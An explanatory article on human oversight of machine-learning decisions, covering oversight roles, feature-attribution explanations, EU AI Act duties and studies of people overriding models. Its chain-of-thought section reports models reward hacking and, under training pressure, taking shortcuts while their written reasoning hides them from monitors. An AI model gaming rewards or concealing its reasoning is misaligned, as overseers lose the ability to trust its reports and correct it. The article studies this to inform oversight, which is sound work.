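# Human roles in overseeing machine-learning decisions, beyond checking explanations

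## What a human overseer can be asked to do

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models to make decisions about people and transactions, or to recommend decisions that a person then makes. Human oversight means that people deliberately monitor such a system and can intervene to reduce the harm it may do. Its most familiar form is the explanation check, in which a person judges a model's decision by reading the reasons or input weights that come with it. Organisations can also ask staff to replace the model's decisions on single cases, or to take over the cases on which the model is unsure. Staff can watch the running system, correct its probabilities, and work out in advance which situations would make it fail.

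These jobs cost different amounts and catch different mistakes. The hardest mistakes to guard against are very rare but cause much of the total loss. A model that makes them can still look excellent in every monthly report, and a person can review its decisions for a year without seeing one. Which kinds of oversight reduce these mistakes is mostly an empirical question, though part of the answer follows from simple arithmetic about who sees which cases.

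### From a probability to a decision

A model of this sort learns from past cases with recorded outcomes. The organisation then deploys it on live cases, each described by a set of inputs. For a payment, these might be the amount, the hour, the country, the age of the receiving account, and how far the payment departs from the customer's habits. The model uses these inputs to compute a number between 0 and 1, which the bank reads as the probability of fraud.

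When a model estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent, somebody at the bank still has to choose the threshold above which the system acts and whether it then blocks the payment, holds it, or asks the customer to confirm. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 will stop more frauds but also more honest customers. The bank can go wrong because the probabilities are inaccurate or, even when they are accurate, because it chose the threshold badly.

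Suppose a bank screens 1,000,000 payments a year, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Its model sorts them as follows.

| | Model flags the payment | Model passes the payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are positive, here fraudulent, so it is 0.1%. A miss is a positive case that the model does not flag, and the bank has 100 of them. A false alarm is a negative case that the model flags, and the bank has 9,990. The model flags only 1% of legitimate payments, but these outnumber frauds by 999 to 1, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. Someone reviewing the flags will see about eleven legitimate payments for every fraud.

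Overall accuracy is a poor guide in these conditions. The model classifies 98.99% of payments correctly, but a system that never flagged anything would score 99.9% while missing every fraud.

Now suppose that ten of the 100 misses cost $5 million each and the other 90 are small by comparison. Those ten are rare high-impact failures, which happen in a tiny share of cases but cause much of the total loss. They make up one payment in 100,000 and cost the bank $50 million. To calculate how much each form of oversight would save, we need evidence on how well people do each job.

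Real fraud is rarer still. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, which uses figures from payment firms across the European Economic Area, roughly 0.015% of card payments and 0.002 to 0.003% of credit transfers by number were fraudulent between 2022 and 2024. At the card rate, a model with the same detection and false alarm rates as the invented one would be right in only about 1.3% of its flags. A low fraud rate can still mean large losses. Credit transfers had a fraud rate of 0.001% by value in 2024, yet they accounted for €2.5 billion of the €4.2 billion that fraudsters took. In more than half of credit transfer fraud by value, the fraudster had manipulated the payer. Such a payment can look normal because the real customer ordered it, and the model's inputs may not include the fact that a stranger on the phone told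 the customer to send the money. Facts about a case that a person has and the model does not are called private information, and they are one of the better reasons to involve a person.

The bank's ten expensive misses may have different causes. Some may be rare cases of a known type of fraud. In invoice fraud, for example, a criminal poses as a supplier and sends a customer new bank details for a real invoice. The fraud team has seen this before and can describe it, but there are too few past examples for the model to have learned the pattern well. Other misses may be of a type nobody has identified, such as a trick that works only on a payment product the bank launched last month. The bank can write a rule for invoice fraud, count how often it happens and train staff to spot it, but it cannot do any of this for the new trick until someone imagines or notices it.

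An older technical term, "unknown unknowns", is close to this distinction. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used it in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* for errors that a deployed model makes with high confidence, typically because its training data do not match the cases it meets in use. To find such errors, they grouped cases with similar inputs and confidence scores, then asked a reliable source for the true answers. They checked more cases in groups where errors turned up, but kept some checks for exploring the other groups. Their definition depends on the model's confidence, not on what the staff know. A fraud team may know all about invoice fraud while the model gives each instance a 0.1% chance of being fraud. A rule that calls a person only when the model is unsure will miss confident errors, and a checklist will miss any kind of error that is not on it.

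### What counts as oversight

The fullest recent attempt to define human oversight came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, with participants from computing, psychology, philosophy and law. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law indicates that they should. Gaube and colleagues measure the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

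This definition is narrower than it seems. "Deliberate" means that the organisation has given somebody the job and trained them for it, so a clerk who happens to notice an odd payment isn't providing oversight. Because the definition requires both monitoring and intervention, it also excludes someone who watches a dashboard but has no authority to intervene. The mention of severity matters a great deal for the bank, because a reviewer who caught 50 of its 100 misses, all of them small, would have halved the number of misses but left the $50 million unchanged.

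Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, which they illustrate from hospitals:

- In *real-time* oversight a person can halt, modify or override single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient.
- In *systemic* oversight people look across many cases and then recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system, or change the work around it. Their example is a system designer who watches for drift, a change in the world or the data that makes a deployed model less accurate.
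- In *compliance* oversight people enforce legal and contractual duties. A hospital compliance officer might use patient reports to require that the developers retrain the model.

The layers are roles, and one person can fill several. A radiologist who overrides a wrong reading and also reports the pattern of errors to the developers is a user of the system, a real-time overseer and a source of information for the systemic layer.

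*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) divides overseers more simply, by whether they could have changed the decision before the system produced it. First-degree overseers could have, while second-degree overseers, such as auditors who read the logs, can only correct it afterwards. If a bank transfer leaves in seconds, a later correction may come too late to recover the money.

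*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's data protection watchdog for its own institutions, calls the real-time layer the most consequential because it is the last window in which a person can act before an output takes effect. That is true of any one decision, but less clearly true of a system that makes a million decisions, where a change to a rule or to the model affects every later payment and a real-time reviewer affects only the payments they review.

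The aims of oversight also differ in how much they demand of people, and Gaube and colleagues rank them from least to most demanding. In a *handover*, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will pass unusual cases to a person. Even a system that registers high uncertainty will carry on unless its designers have built a mechanism to stop it. *Error detection* requires a person to recognise a wrong output and decide whether to override it, and overseers often fail to notice malfunctions. *Synergy* requires people to intervene on wrong outputs and leave right ones alone often enough that person and model together do better than either alone.

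An organisation worried about rare disasters may not need synergy. The bank could sensibly accept a slightly worse average result, with more delayed payments and more annoyed customers, if that prevented most of the ten large losses. Such oversight would look like a failure in an experiment that measured only average accuracy.

All of these aims depend on the same practical conditions. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar's report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, lists sufficient control over the system, adequate knowledge of the situation and fitting intentions. Gaube and colleagues divide the knowledge condition into three steps. The relevant cue has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A bank employee reviewing a manipulated customer's transfer may fail at the first step, because the cue is in a phone call and the screen shows a normal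 payment.

### Five jobs

Definitions of this kind leave open what a particular person does at work. The table sets out five jobs that an organisation can assign.

| Job | What the person sees | What the person can change | When the person acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation reviewer | One decision, with the reasons or input weights given for it | Whether that decision stands | Before it takes effect, or in a later audit |
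| Decider of single cases | One case, usually the model's recommendation, and sometimes private information | The outcome of that case | Before it takes effect |
| Monitor | Alerts, logs and running totals for the whole system | Whether the system keeps running, and who has control | While the system runs |
| Calibrator | Stated probabilities beside observed outcomes, over many cases | The probabilities and the threshold | At intervals, once outcomes are in |
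| Scenario planner | The system's design and limits, past incidents, imagined situations | Rules, limits, tests and response plans | Before deployment, and again before trouble comes |

At the bank, the explanation reviewer opens a flagged payment, reads that the model gave most weight to a new payee and a large amount, and judges whether those are good reasons. The decider of single cases decides what should happen to the payment, and may do so without reading any explanation, for example by calling the customer. A case reaches the decider either through an override, in which the person replaces a decision the model has already made, or through a referral, in which a rule passes the case from the model to the person, often because the model's probability falls in an uncertain middle range.

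A human monitor watches the system as a whole rather than individual payments. If fraud flags drop by half overnight, a data feed has probably broken, and reading explanations of single decisions would not reveal that. According to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), people in this position may take manual control, overwrite outputs, stop the system, or call in developers who can alter it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats it as normal to give the job either to people who know the subject, here fraud investigators, or to people trained to spot AI failures.

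A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the payments it gives a 20% chance of fraud turn out to be fraudulent. The calibrator checks whether this still holds and corrects the system if it does not. The work is slow because customers may take weeks to report a fraud, but one correction changes how the system treats every later payment. The scenario planner works before there are any outcomes. At the bank, this person might ask what would happen if a criminal took over a supplier's email account, then write a rule that holds the first large payment to any changed bank details until someone has phoned the supplier.

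In the running example, the choice among these jobs affects whether anyone sees the ten expensive frauds, all of which are among the 989,110 payments that the model passed. An explanation reviewer who works through the 10,890 flagged payments will see none of them, however good the explanations and however careful the reviewer. The decider of single cases will not see them either, unless something other than the model's flag refers them, such as a rule that refers every transfer above a certain sum. If the bank has people read the passed payments too, they will come across an expensive fraud about once in every 99,000 payments.

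The other jobs may not do better. Ten cases a year are far too few for a calibrator to make precise estimates. A monitor's totals will hardly change when one payment in 100,000 goes wrong, and the scenario planner may prepare for the wrong scenario.

Organisations can combine the jobs, and most large ones probably should, but adding people creates a risk that each will leave the work to someone else. Gaube and colleagues found this risk between two official overseers when they wrote down who was responsible for what in a hiring system they used as a test case.

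### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this into a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, meaning the developer, must supply such a system in a form that enables overseers to do five things, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor its operation;
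- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

The organisation that uses the system has a matching duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

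The five abilities fit the roles of explanation reviewer, decider of single cases and monitor fairly well. None of them involves correcting probabilities, moving a threshold or preparing for scenarios, though the Act has separate requirements on managing risk. In the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg likewise describes the Act's concept of oversight as much narrower than the range of things people can do, which includes re-examining a decision after someone contests it. The article also lists what overseers must be able to do but sets no standard for how often they must succeed. Laux complained that the draft law required effective oversight with little guidance on how to achieve it, and this complaint still largely applies to the final wording of Article 14.

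The human oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. It was due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, as the National Law Review notes, but EU legislators postponed it that July, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, among other reasons. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies Article 14 from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

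The duty would probably not apply to the bank's payment screen. *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists models that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk but excepts systems for detecting financial fraud. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Commission interprets that exception as covering only systems whose main intended purpose is fraud detection. The same bank's credit-scoring model is therefore high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page explains that a public agency's model for flagging suspicious benefit claims is also high-risk, even when a human case handler then investigates each one, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment that someone depends on.

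## Checking the model's explanations

Suppose the bank's model gives a payment a 60.1% chance of being fraudulent. That is above the bank's 50% threshold, so the system holds the payment. Software then calculates how much each input contributed to that figure, or a language model writes a short paragraph of reasons. To check the explanation, a reviewer reads it alongside the payment's details and judges whether it justifies holding the money, then either confirms the hold or releases the payment. Auditors do much the same weeks later with a sample of past decisions.

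The reviewer's judgment is harder than it looks because the reasons show only which inputs raised or lowered the model's score, but the reviewer has to decide whether a criminal is behind the payment. To decide that, the reviewer needs to know whether the inputs are correct, whether they point to fraud in this case, and whether some important fact is missing.

### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

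Feature attribution gives each input a number for its part in one prediction. A widely used version relies on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the inputs are the players, and they divide the gap between the model's prediction for this case and its average prediction. If f(x) is the prediction for this payment, E[f(X)] is the average prediction over all payments, and φ₁ to φₙ are the contributions of the n inputs, then

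φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Many divisions would satisfy this equation. Shapley's method picks one by fixing the inputs one at a time. It starts from the average prediction, which is the best guess before any input is known. The software then fixes one input at its value for this payment, lets the others vary as they do across other payments, and records how far the model's average output moves. It fixes the remaining inputs one at a time in the same way until it reaches the actual prediction. The size of each step depends on the order, so the method averages each input's step over all possible orders.

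Suppose the bank's model has only three inputs, and the payment is a large transfer to a new payee at 3 a.m. The average prediction is 0.1%, the same as the base rate. The steps below are in percentage points and use invented outputs for each combination of inputs.

| Order of revealing the inputs | New payee | Large amount | Night hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee, amount, hour | +4 | +44 | +12 |
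| Payee, hour, amount | +4 | +56 | 0 |
| Amount, payee, hour | +46 | +2 | +12 |
| Amount, hour, payee | +58 | +2 | 0 |
| Hour, payee, amount | +4 | +56 | 0 |
| Hour, amount, payee | +58 | +2 | 0 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | +29 | +27 | +4 |

The three averages add up to 60 percentage points, which is the prediction of 60.1% minus the average of 0.1%. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million combinations of them, so software usually approximates the values or uses the structure of a particular kind of model.

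The reviewer normally sees only the bottom row, drawn as a bar chart, and can easily misread it. A new payee adds only 4 of its 29 points on its own. The other 25 come from the combination of a new payee and a large amount.

This arithmetic does not depend on whether the payment is fraudulent. A customer might buy a used boat from a stranger in the middle of the night. If that payment has the same three input values as a theft, the model gives both 60.1% and the software draws the same three bars. An explanation computed only from the model and its inputs cannot distinguish two cases with identical inputs. The reviewer needs something else to tell them apart, such as private information.

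Some errors show up on the chart. Perhaps the bank has paid this supplier for years, but a merger of two databases reset the date on which the payee first appeared. A reviewer who knows the supplier will see a tall bar for "new payee" and realise that the input is wrong. But the chart has no bar for a fact that is missing from the model's inputs. If a customer was manipulated into making a transfer, the chart might show only small bars for an ordinary amount and a daytime hour. It would accurately show how the model reached its prediction, even though the prediction was wrong.

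### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can turn such charts into sentences. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes Explingo, a system in which one language model writes up the Shapley values as prose and another grades the result for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The paper also summarises work by Martens and colleagues, in which general users found such stories more convincing than the raw values in 93% of cases. The users also understood the model's reasoning much better, but this had no effect on whether they agreed with its decisions.

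In other systems, the language model both makes the prediction and writes the reasons for it, so the reasons are just more output. Shapley values have to add up to the prediction, apart from approximation error, but no similar constraint ties written reasons to the calculation behind the answer. Marusich and colleagues point out that a language model can make its reasons more or less persuasive regardless of how confident it is in the prediction.

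For the boat purchase, the late hour, the unfamiliar payee and the size of the transfer are consistent with both a stolen account and a genuine purchase. A language model might write that they are consistent with a stolen account, but that explanation, however well written, does not help the reviewer choose between the two.

### Experiments with and without explanations

Researchers had reason to doubt the value of checking explanations even before language models could write them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts two of the early experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice large errors, because they focused on the model's reasoning instead of the case. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more willing to accept advice,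 whether it was right or wrong.

Explanations written by a language model have not clearly done better. Marusich and colleagues recruited 320 people online and asked each to judge 20 cases, either whether a person earned more than a set income or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw predictions by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that was right in roughly 67 to 76% of cases. One group saw only the predictions. The others also read explanations that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

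The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy. People followed the model significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. An exploratory analysis suggests this did not help because they followed wrong predictions more often too, and that increase was at least as large as the increase for right ones. The extremely persuasive explanations seem to have been too persuasive, since people spent much longer on them and followed the model less than with the milder ones. About 30% of participants beat the model's accuracy when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% with the persuasive ones, though this gap could be due to chance.

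Mishra and colleagues measured separately how often people caught the model's errors. They asked 240 people whether the prices in German used-car listings were reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model. Each person judged 16 listings, chosen so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only an overall verdict, while others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the car's specifications. Half of each group also received written explanations.

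| What participants saw | Correct final decisions | Followed the advice when it was right | Overrode the advice when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 62% | 68% | 44% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63% | 72% | 36% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 64% | 72% | 40% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all explained | 67% | 77% | 35% |

People made more correct decisions with the fuller displays because they followed the advice more often, and the advice was usually right. They did not get better at spotting when it was wrong. All four groups scored below the 75% they would have reached by following the advice every time.

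The explanations improved accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount, but their effect on catching errors was too small to distinguish from chance. The separate verdicts reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 42% to 36% across the groups, and from 37.5% to 25% where the two verdicts agreed. The researchers had arranged the listings so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. Participants apparently still took it as confirmation, even though both verdicts came from the same model.

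This can be a bad trade for an organisation that worries about rare disasters. If the figures are taken at face value, moving from the plainest display to the fullest one prevents about seven needless overrides in every 100 decisions but lets through two more of the model's errors. The most accurate display is therefore also the more expensive one if an uncaught error costs more than about 3.6 times as much as a needless override. A $5 million fraud costs far more than a delayed payment. However, the experiment is only a rough guide to the bank's problem, because a quarter of the advice was wrong and no single mistake was especially costly.

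Part of the trouble may be that people do not read explanations closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which participants predicted which university students would drop out. They made a first choice, saw a suggestion from an AI system that was right 73% of the time, and then made a final choice. Most also saw how important each input was, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text, and some of these explanations came from the SHAP software package. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

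Carelessness doesn't fully explain this, because the hidden instruction came with the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the same answer as the AI. People who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took over 20 seconds, probably because they spent longer on the hard cases. When the AI agreed with their first choice, they also spent only a little over half as long on the second as when it disagreed. Skimming an explanation for something one already believes is a reasonable way to save time, but it means that errors shared by the model and the reviewer get the least attention.

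### Learning from outcomes

People might use explanations better if they found out afterwards whether they had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis of people working with AI, and compared each combination of person and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. They report the difference in standard deviations, with a positive number meaning that the combination did better.

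When people had explanations but no outcome feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they had both, it did better by 0.30, but the 95% interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

The pattern makes sense, since people who see outcomes can learn which kinds of reasons tend to accompany wrong answers, but the evidence for it is thin. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none compared otherwise similar people with and without it. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, although the direction of the result held when Berger and colleagues accounted for the other study characteristics in the original meta-analysis. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they had been right, and explanations still did not improve accuracy,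 though twenty judgments may be too few to learn from.

Even if feedback works, it will be scarcest for the most damaging failures. A bank reviewer can learn from plenty of false alarms but only, say, ten expensive frauds a year, and may find out about those frauds late. Berger and colleagues themselves warn that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning.

### Written reasoning that omits the shortcut

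Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. This text looks like better evidence than reasons written afterwards, because the model produces it on the way to the answer. Developers use it to look for reward hacking, in which a model in training earns a high score through a shortcut. For example, a model meant to write working software might write code that only returns the answers the tests expect. In March 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* described reading this reasoning as a promising way to detect reward hacking, because people could not keep up with increasingly complex outputs by inspecting them manually.

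This went wrong in a later training run at Google, which had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that features of the solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common during training, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

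Training strengthens whatever raises the score. If a model loses points for mentioning a shortcut, it can regain them by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it, and not mentioning it may be easier. Google also examined a comparable run in which the scoring process could not see the reasoning. Mentions of the shortcut stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the penalty caused them to disappear. Dragan and Popa cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

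The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* describes a similar accident, in which Anthropic exposed the reasoning of its Claude Mythos Preview model to the scoring process in about 8% of training episodes. OpenAI found that it had made the same mistake in training some of its recent models, but presented evidence that their reasoning was still useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Such exposure evidently does not always do measurable damage.

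A model's reasoning can also become misleading when no penalty targets mentions of shortcuts. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Black and colleagues (2026) trained openly available models on programming tasks. When they added a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, the models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described genuinely solving the problem.

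A bank could unintentionally create similar pressure by training a language model on reviewers' ratings of its fraud rationales. The model would learn to write rationales that reviewers rate highly, which may not be the ones that expose its mistakes. Written reasoning is safer to use as a lead to investigate. Researchers at Anthropic who study sabotage by AI models say they treat reasoning transcripts cautiously for this reason, and also look at how a model's behaviour changes when they alter the situation.

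### Where explanations help

Explanations are more useful to developers than to reviewers of single cases, because feature attribution often measures exactly what developers need to know. Suppose the bank's training data include a field showing whether the fraud team has opened a case. In past data this field is an almost perfect sign of fraud, but in live use it is always blank when the payment arrives. The model will do very well in tests but badly in live use. A developer who averages the size of the Shapley values over thousands of test payments will see that this field has by far the largest average, recognise the problem and remove the field. The developer can then retrain the model and measure whether it improves, which a reviewer checking a single payment cannot do.

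Explanations help reviewers when they make the answer easier to verify. Mishra and colleagues draw this idea from a 2024 paper by Fok and Weld, who argued that explanations rarely help people and AI together outperform either alone unless people can use them to check the answer. This may explain the result of the car experiment, in which the explanations described how the system had reached its verdict but gave participants no new evidence about the car.

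Suppose a system flags an invoice as possible fraud. If its stated reason is that the payment is unusual for this customer, the reviewer may need an hour to find out whether that matters. A better reason would be that the bank details on the invoice differ from those on the supplier's last 14 invoices, with a link to each one. The reviewer can compare the account numbers in a minute and see whether the language model made up the discrepancy. If the discrepancy is real, the reviewer can phone the supplier on a number already on file.

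Explanations can also improve average results when the model is more accurate than the people using it, simply by persuading them to follow it more often. This is useful for routine decisions. The benefit also seems to depend on the task. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment at a public art festival in which explanations helped people make better decisions about mushrooms.

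## Accepting or overriding single decisions

The classic argument for letting people override a model comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl imagined a formula that uses facts such as age and academic field to predict whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. The formula gives a probability of 90%, but the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would now ignore the formula, even if it usually predicts better than the doctor does.

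The doctor's private information is unusually good because the formula lacks it, the doctor can be certain of it, and it almost settles the question. A statistician could add broken legs to the formula, but the past data will contain very few professors with broken legs, and the other rare events that keep people at home are too many to list. The bank has the same problem with its expensive frauds. Suppose the model estimates a 0.1% chance that a $5 million payment to a supplier's new account is fraudulent, but an employee spoke to the supplier that morning and knows it has not changed banks. The employee should stop the payment.

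In most disagreements with a model, though, the person is reacting to something the model has already taken into account. An employee might stop a payment because the amount seems large, for example, but the model has learned from far more large payments than the employee has seen. Meehl later warned, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), that experts who can override a formula tend to find too many exceptions and become less accurate than the formula alone.

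### Combining two opinions

Probability theory gives an exact rule for how far a second opinion should change the first. The rule is easiest to state in odds, where a probability of 80% becomes odds of 4 to 1. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio (LR), which is how many times more common that evidence is among positive cases than among negative ones:

odds after both opinions = odds before × LR(model) × LR(person, given the model's output)

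Suppose a payment has a 50% prior probability of fraud, and the model and an employee each separately estimate the probability at 80%. Each opinion alone turns odds of 1 to 1 into 4 to 1, so each has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the opinions are independent, the odds rise to 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Independent here means that knowing the model's output doesn't help predict the employee's opinion, either among frauds or among legitimate payments. If both opinions rest on the same evidence, the employee's opinion multiplies the odds by 1 instead of 4, and the probability stays at 80%.

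The gap between these two answers can be much wider for rare events. Suppose the base rate of fraud is 0.1%, and the model and the employee each put the chance of fraud at 20%. Each has raised the odds from 1:999 to 1:4, a likelihood ratio of about 250. If they used the same evidence, the combined answer is 20%, but if their evidence was independent, it is about 98%. Averaging the two opinions gives 20% either way. The right answer depends on where each opinion came from, so it can't be worked out from the two numbers alone.

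The same rule shows how a broken leg differs from a hunch. Suppose the employee feels uneasy about 80% of frauds and 10% of legitimate payments, for reasons unrelated to the model's inputs. The unease has a likelihood ratio of 8, so it should raise the model's estimate from 0.1% to only 0.8%. Suppose instead that the employee phones the supplier, who denies having changed its bank details. If suppliers deny the change in 99% of frauds and, perhaps because the wrong person answers the phone, in one in 1,000 legitimate changes, the likelihood ratio is 990 and the probability rises to about 50%.

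The hunch may still be worth acting on. A 0.8% chance of losing $5 million is an expected loss of $40,000, which easily justifies a phone call. The same hunch would be a poor reason to delay a $200 payment. An employee can be right to intervene on very large payments even if nearly every intervention proves unnecessary.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. In some American courts, an algorithm recommends release or detention based on the predicted risk of misconduct, and the judge can override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved. Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so they used statistical methods to account for this.

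They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of the judges' overrides were no better than rejecting recommendations at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence on why. The better judges were more likely to use relevant private information and overreacted less to highly salient events. Both habits would matter at the bank. After losing $5 million to invoice fraud, its staff might overreact by holding every supplier payment for a month, although the chance that any one payment is fraudulent has hardly changed.

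Judges also respond to pressures that have little to do with the defendant. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the defendant commits another crime.

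More public scrutiny doesn't seem to fix this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges became much more likely just before their re-election votes to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual release decisions. A bank that threatens to punish staff for missed frauds might likewise change how often they override the model without improving their choice of which cases to override.

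### Radiologists with a better model

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found a less obvious problem than people ignoring good advice, and showing people that the advice is good might not be enough to fix it. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI system, an academic image classifier called CheXpert, used only the X-ray.

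The clinical history was private information in the sense used here. A cloudy patch on a lung is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough. Since most of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers treated the combined opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer.

The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to the system's, but on average did not make them more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, brought their probabilities about 4% closer to the specialists' answer. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that an ideal combination of the system's prediction and a radiologist's reading would be more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so the readings did add useful information.

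The average concealed gains and losses that cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the AI system was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. They also got worse when they had been confident, without its help, that the condition was absent. Someone who combined evidence correctly would not be expected to do worse after receiving more of it, so the radiologists were making some systematic mistake. To find it, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation:

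log(final odds) = b × log(LR of the AI prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A radiologist who combined the AI prediction with their own reading perfectly would have b = 1 and d = 1, and would calculate the likelihood ratio after allowing for what the X-ray had already shown. In the version that best fitted the data, b was 0.26, d was 0.88, and the likelihood ratio was calculated without that allowance. The radiologists gave the AI prediction far too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

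Someone who gives good advice too little weight loses some of its value but still moves in the right direction, while ignoring the overlap between the advice and their own evidence can move them in the wrong one. Suppose that 20% of patients have a condition, and that for one patient a radiologist puts the chance at 80% and the AI system puts it at 40%. Taken separately, the 40% looks like further evidence for the condition because it is above the base rate. Someone who gave it full weight would go up to 91%, and a radiologist with the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated would go up to about 81%. But if the AI system usually gives more than 40% for X-rays that make a radiologist 80% sure, the 40% is a reason to lower the estimate.

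The radiologists made this kind of mistake in the experiment. When the AI prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the average probability they gave, whereas a correct calculation would have lowered it. In about 23% of readings, ignoring the overlap reverses the direction of the correction, and AI assistance made radiologists less accurate on these readings.

Short training did not prevent the problem. Before they started, the radiologists read about how the AI system worked, looked at 50 example patients with its output, and answered comprehension questions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI system or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction.

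### Giving advice the same weight every time

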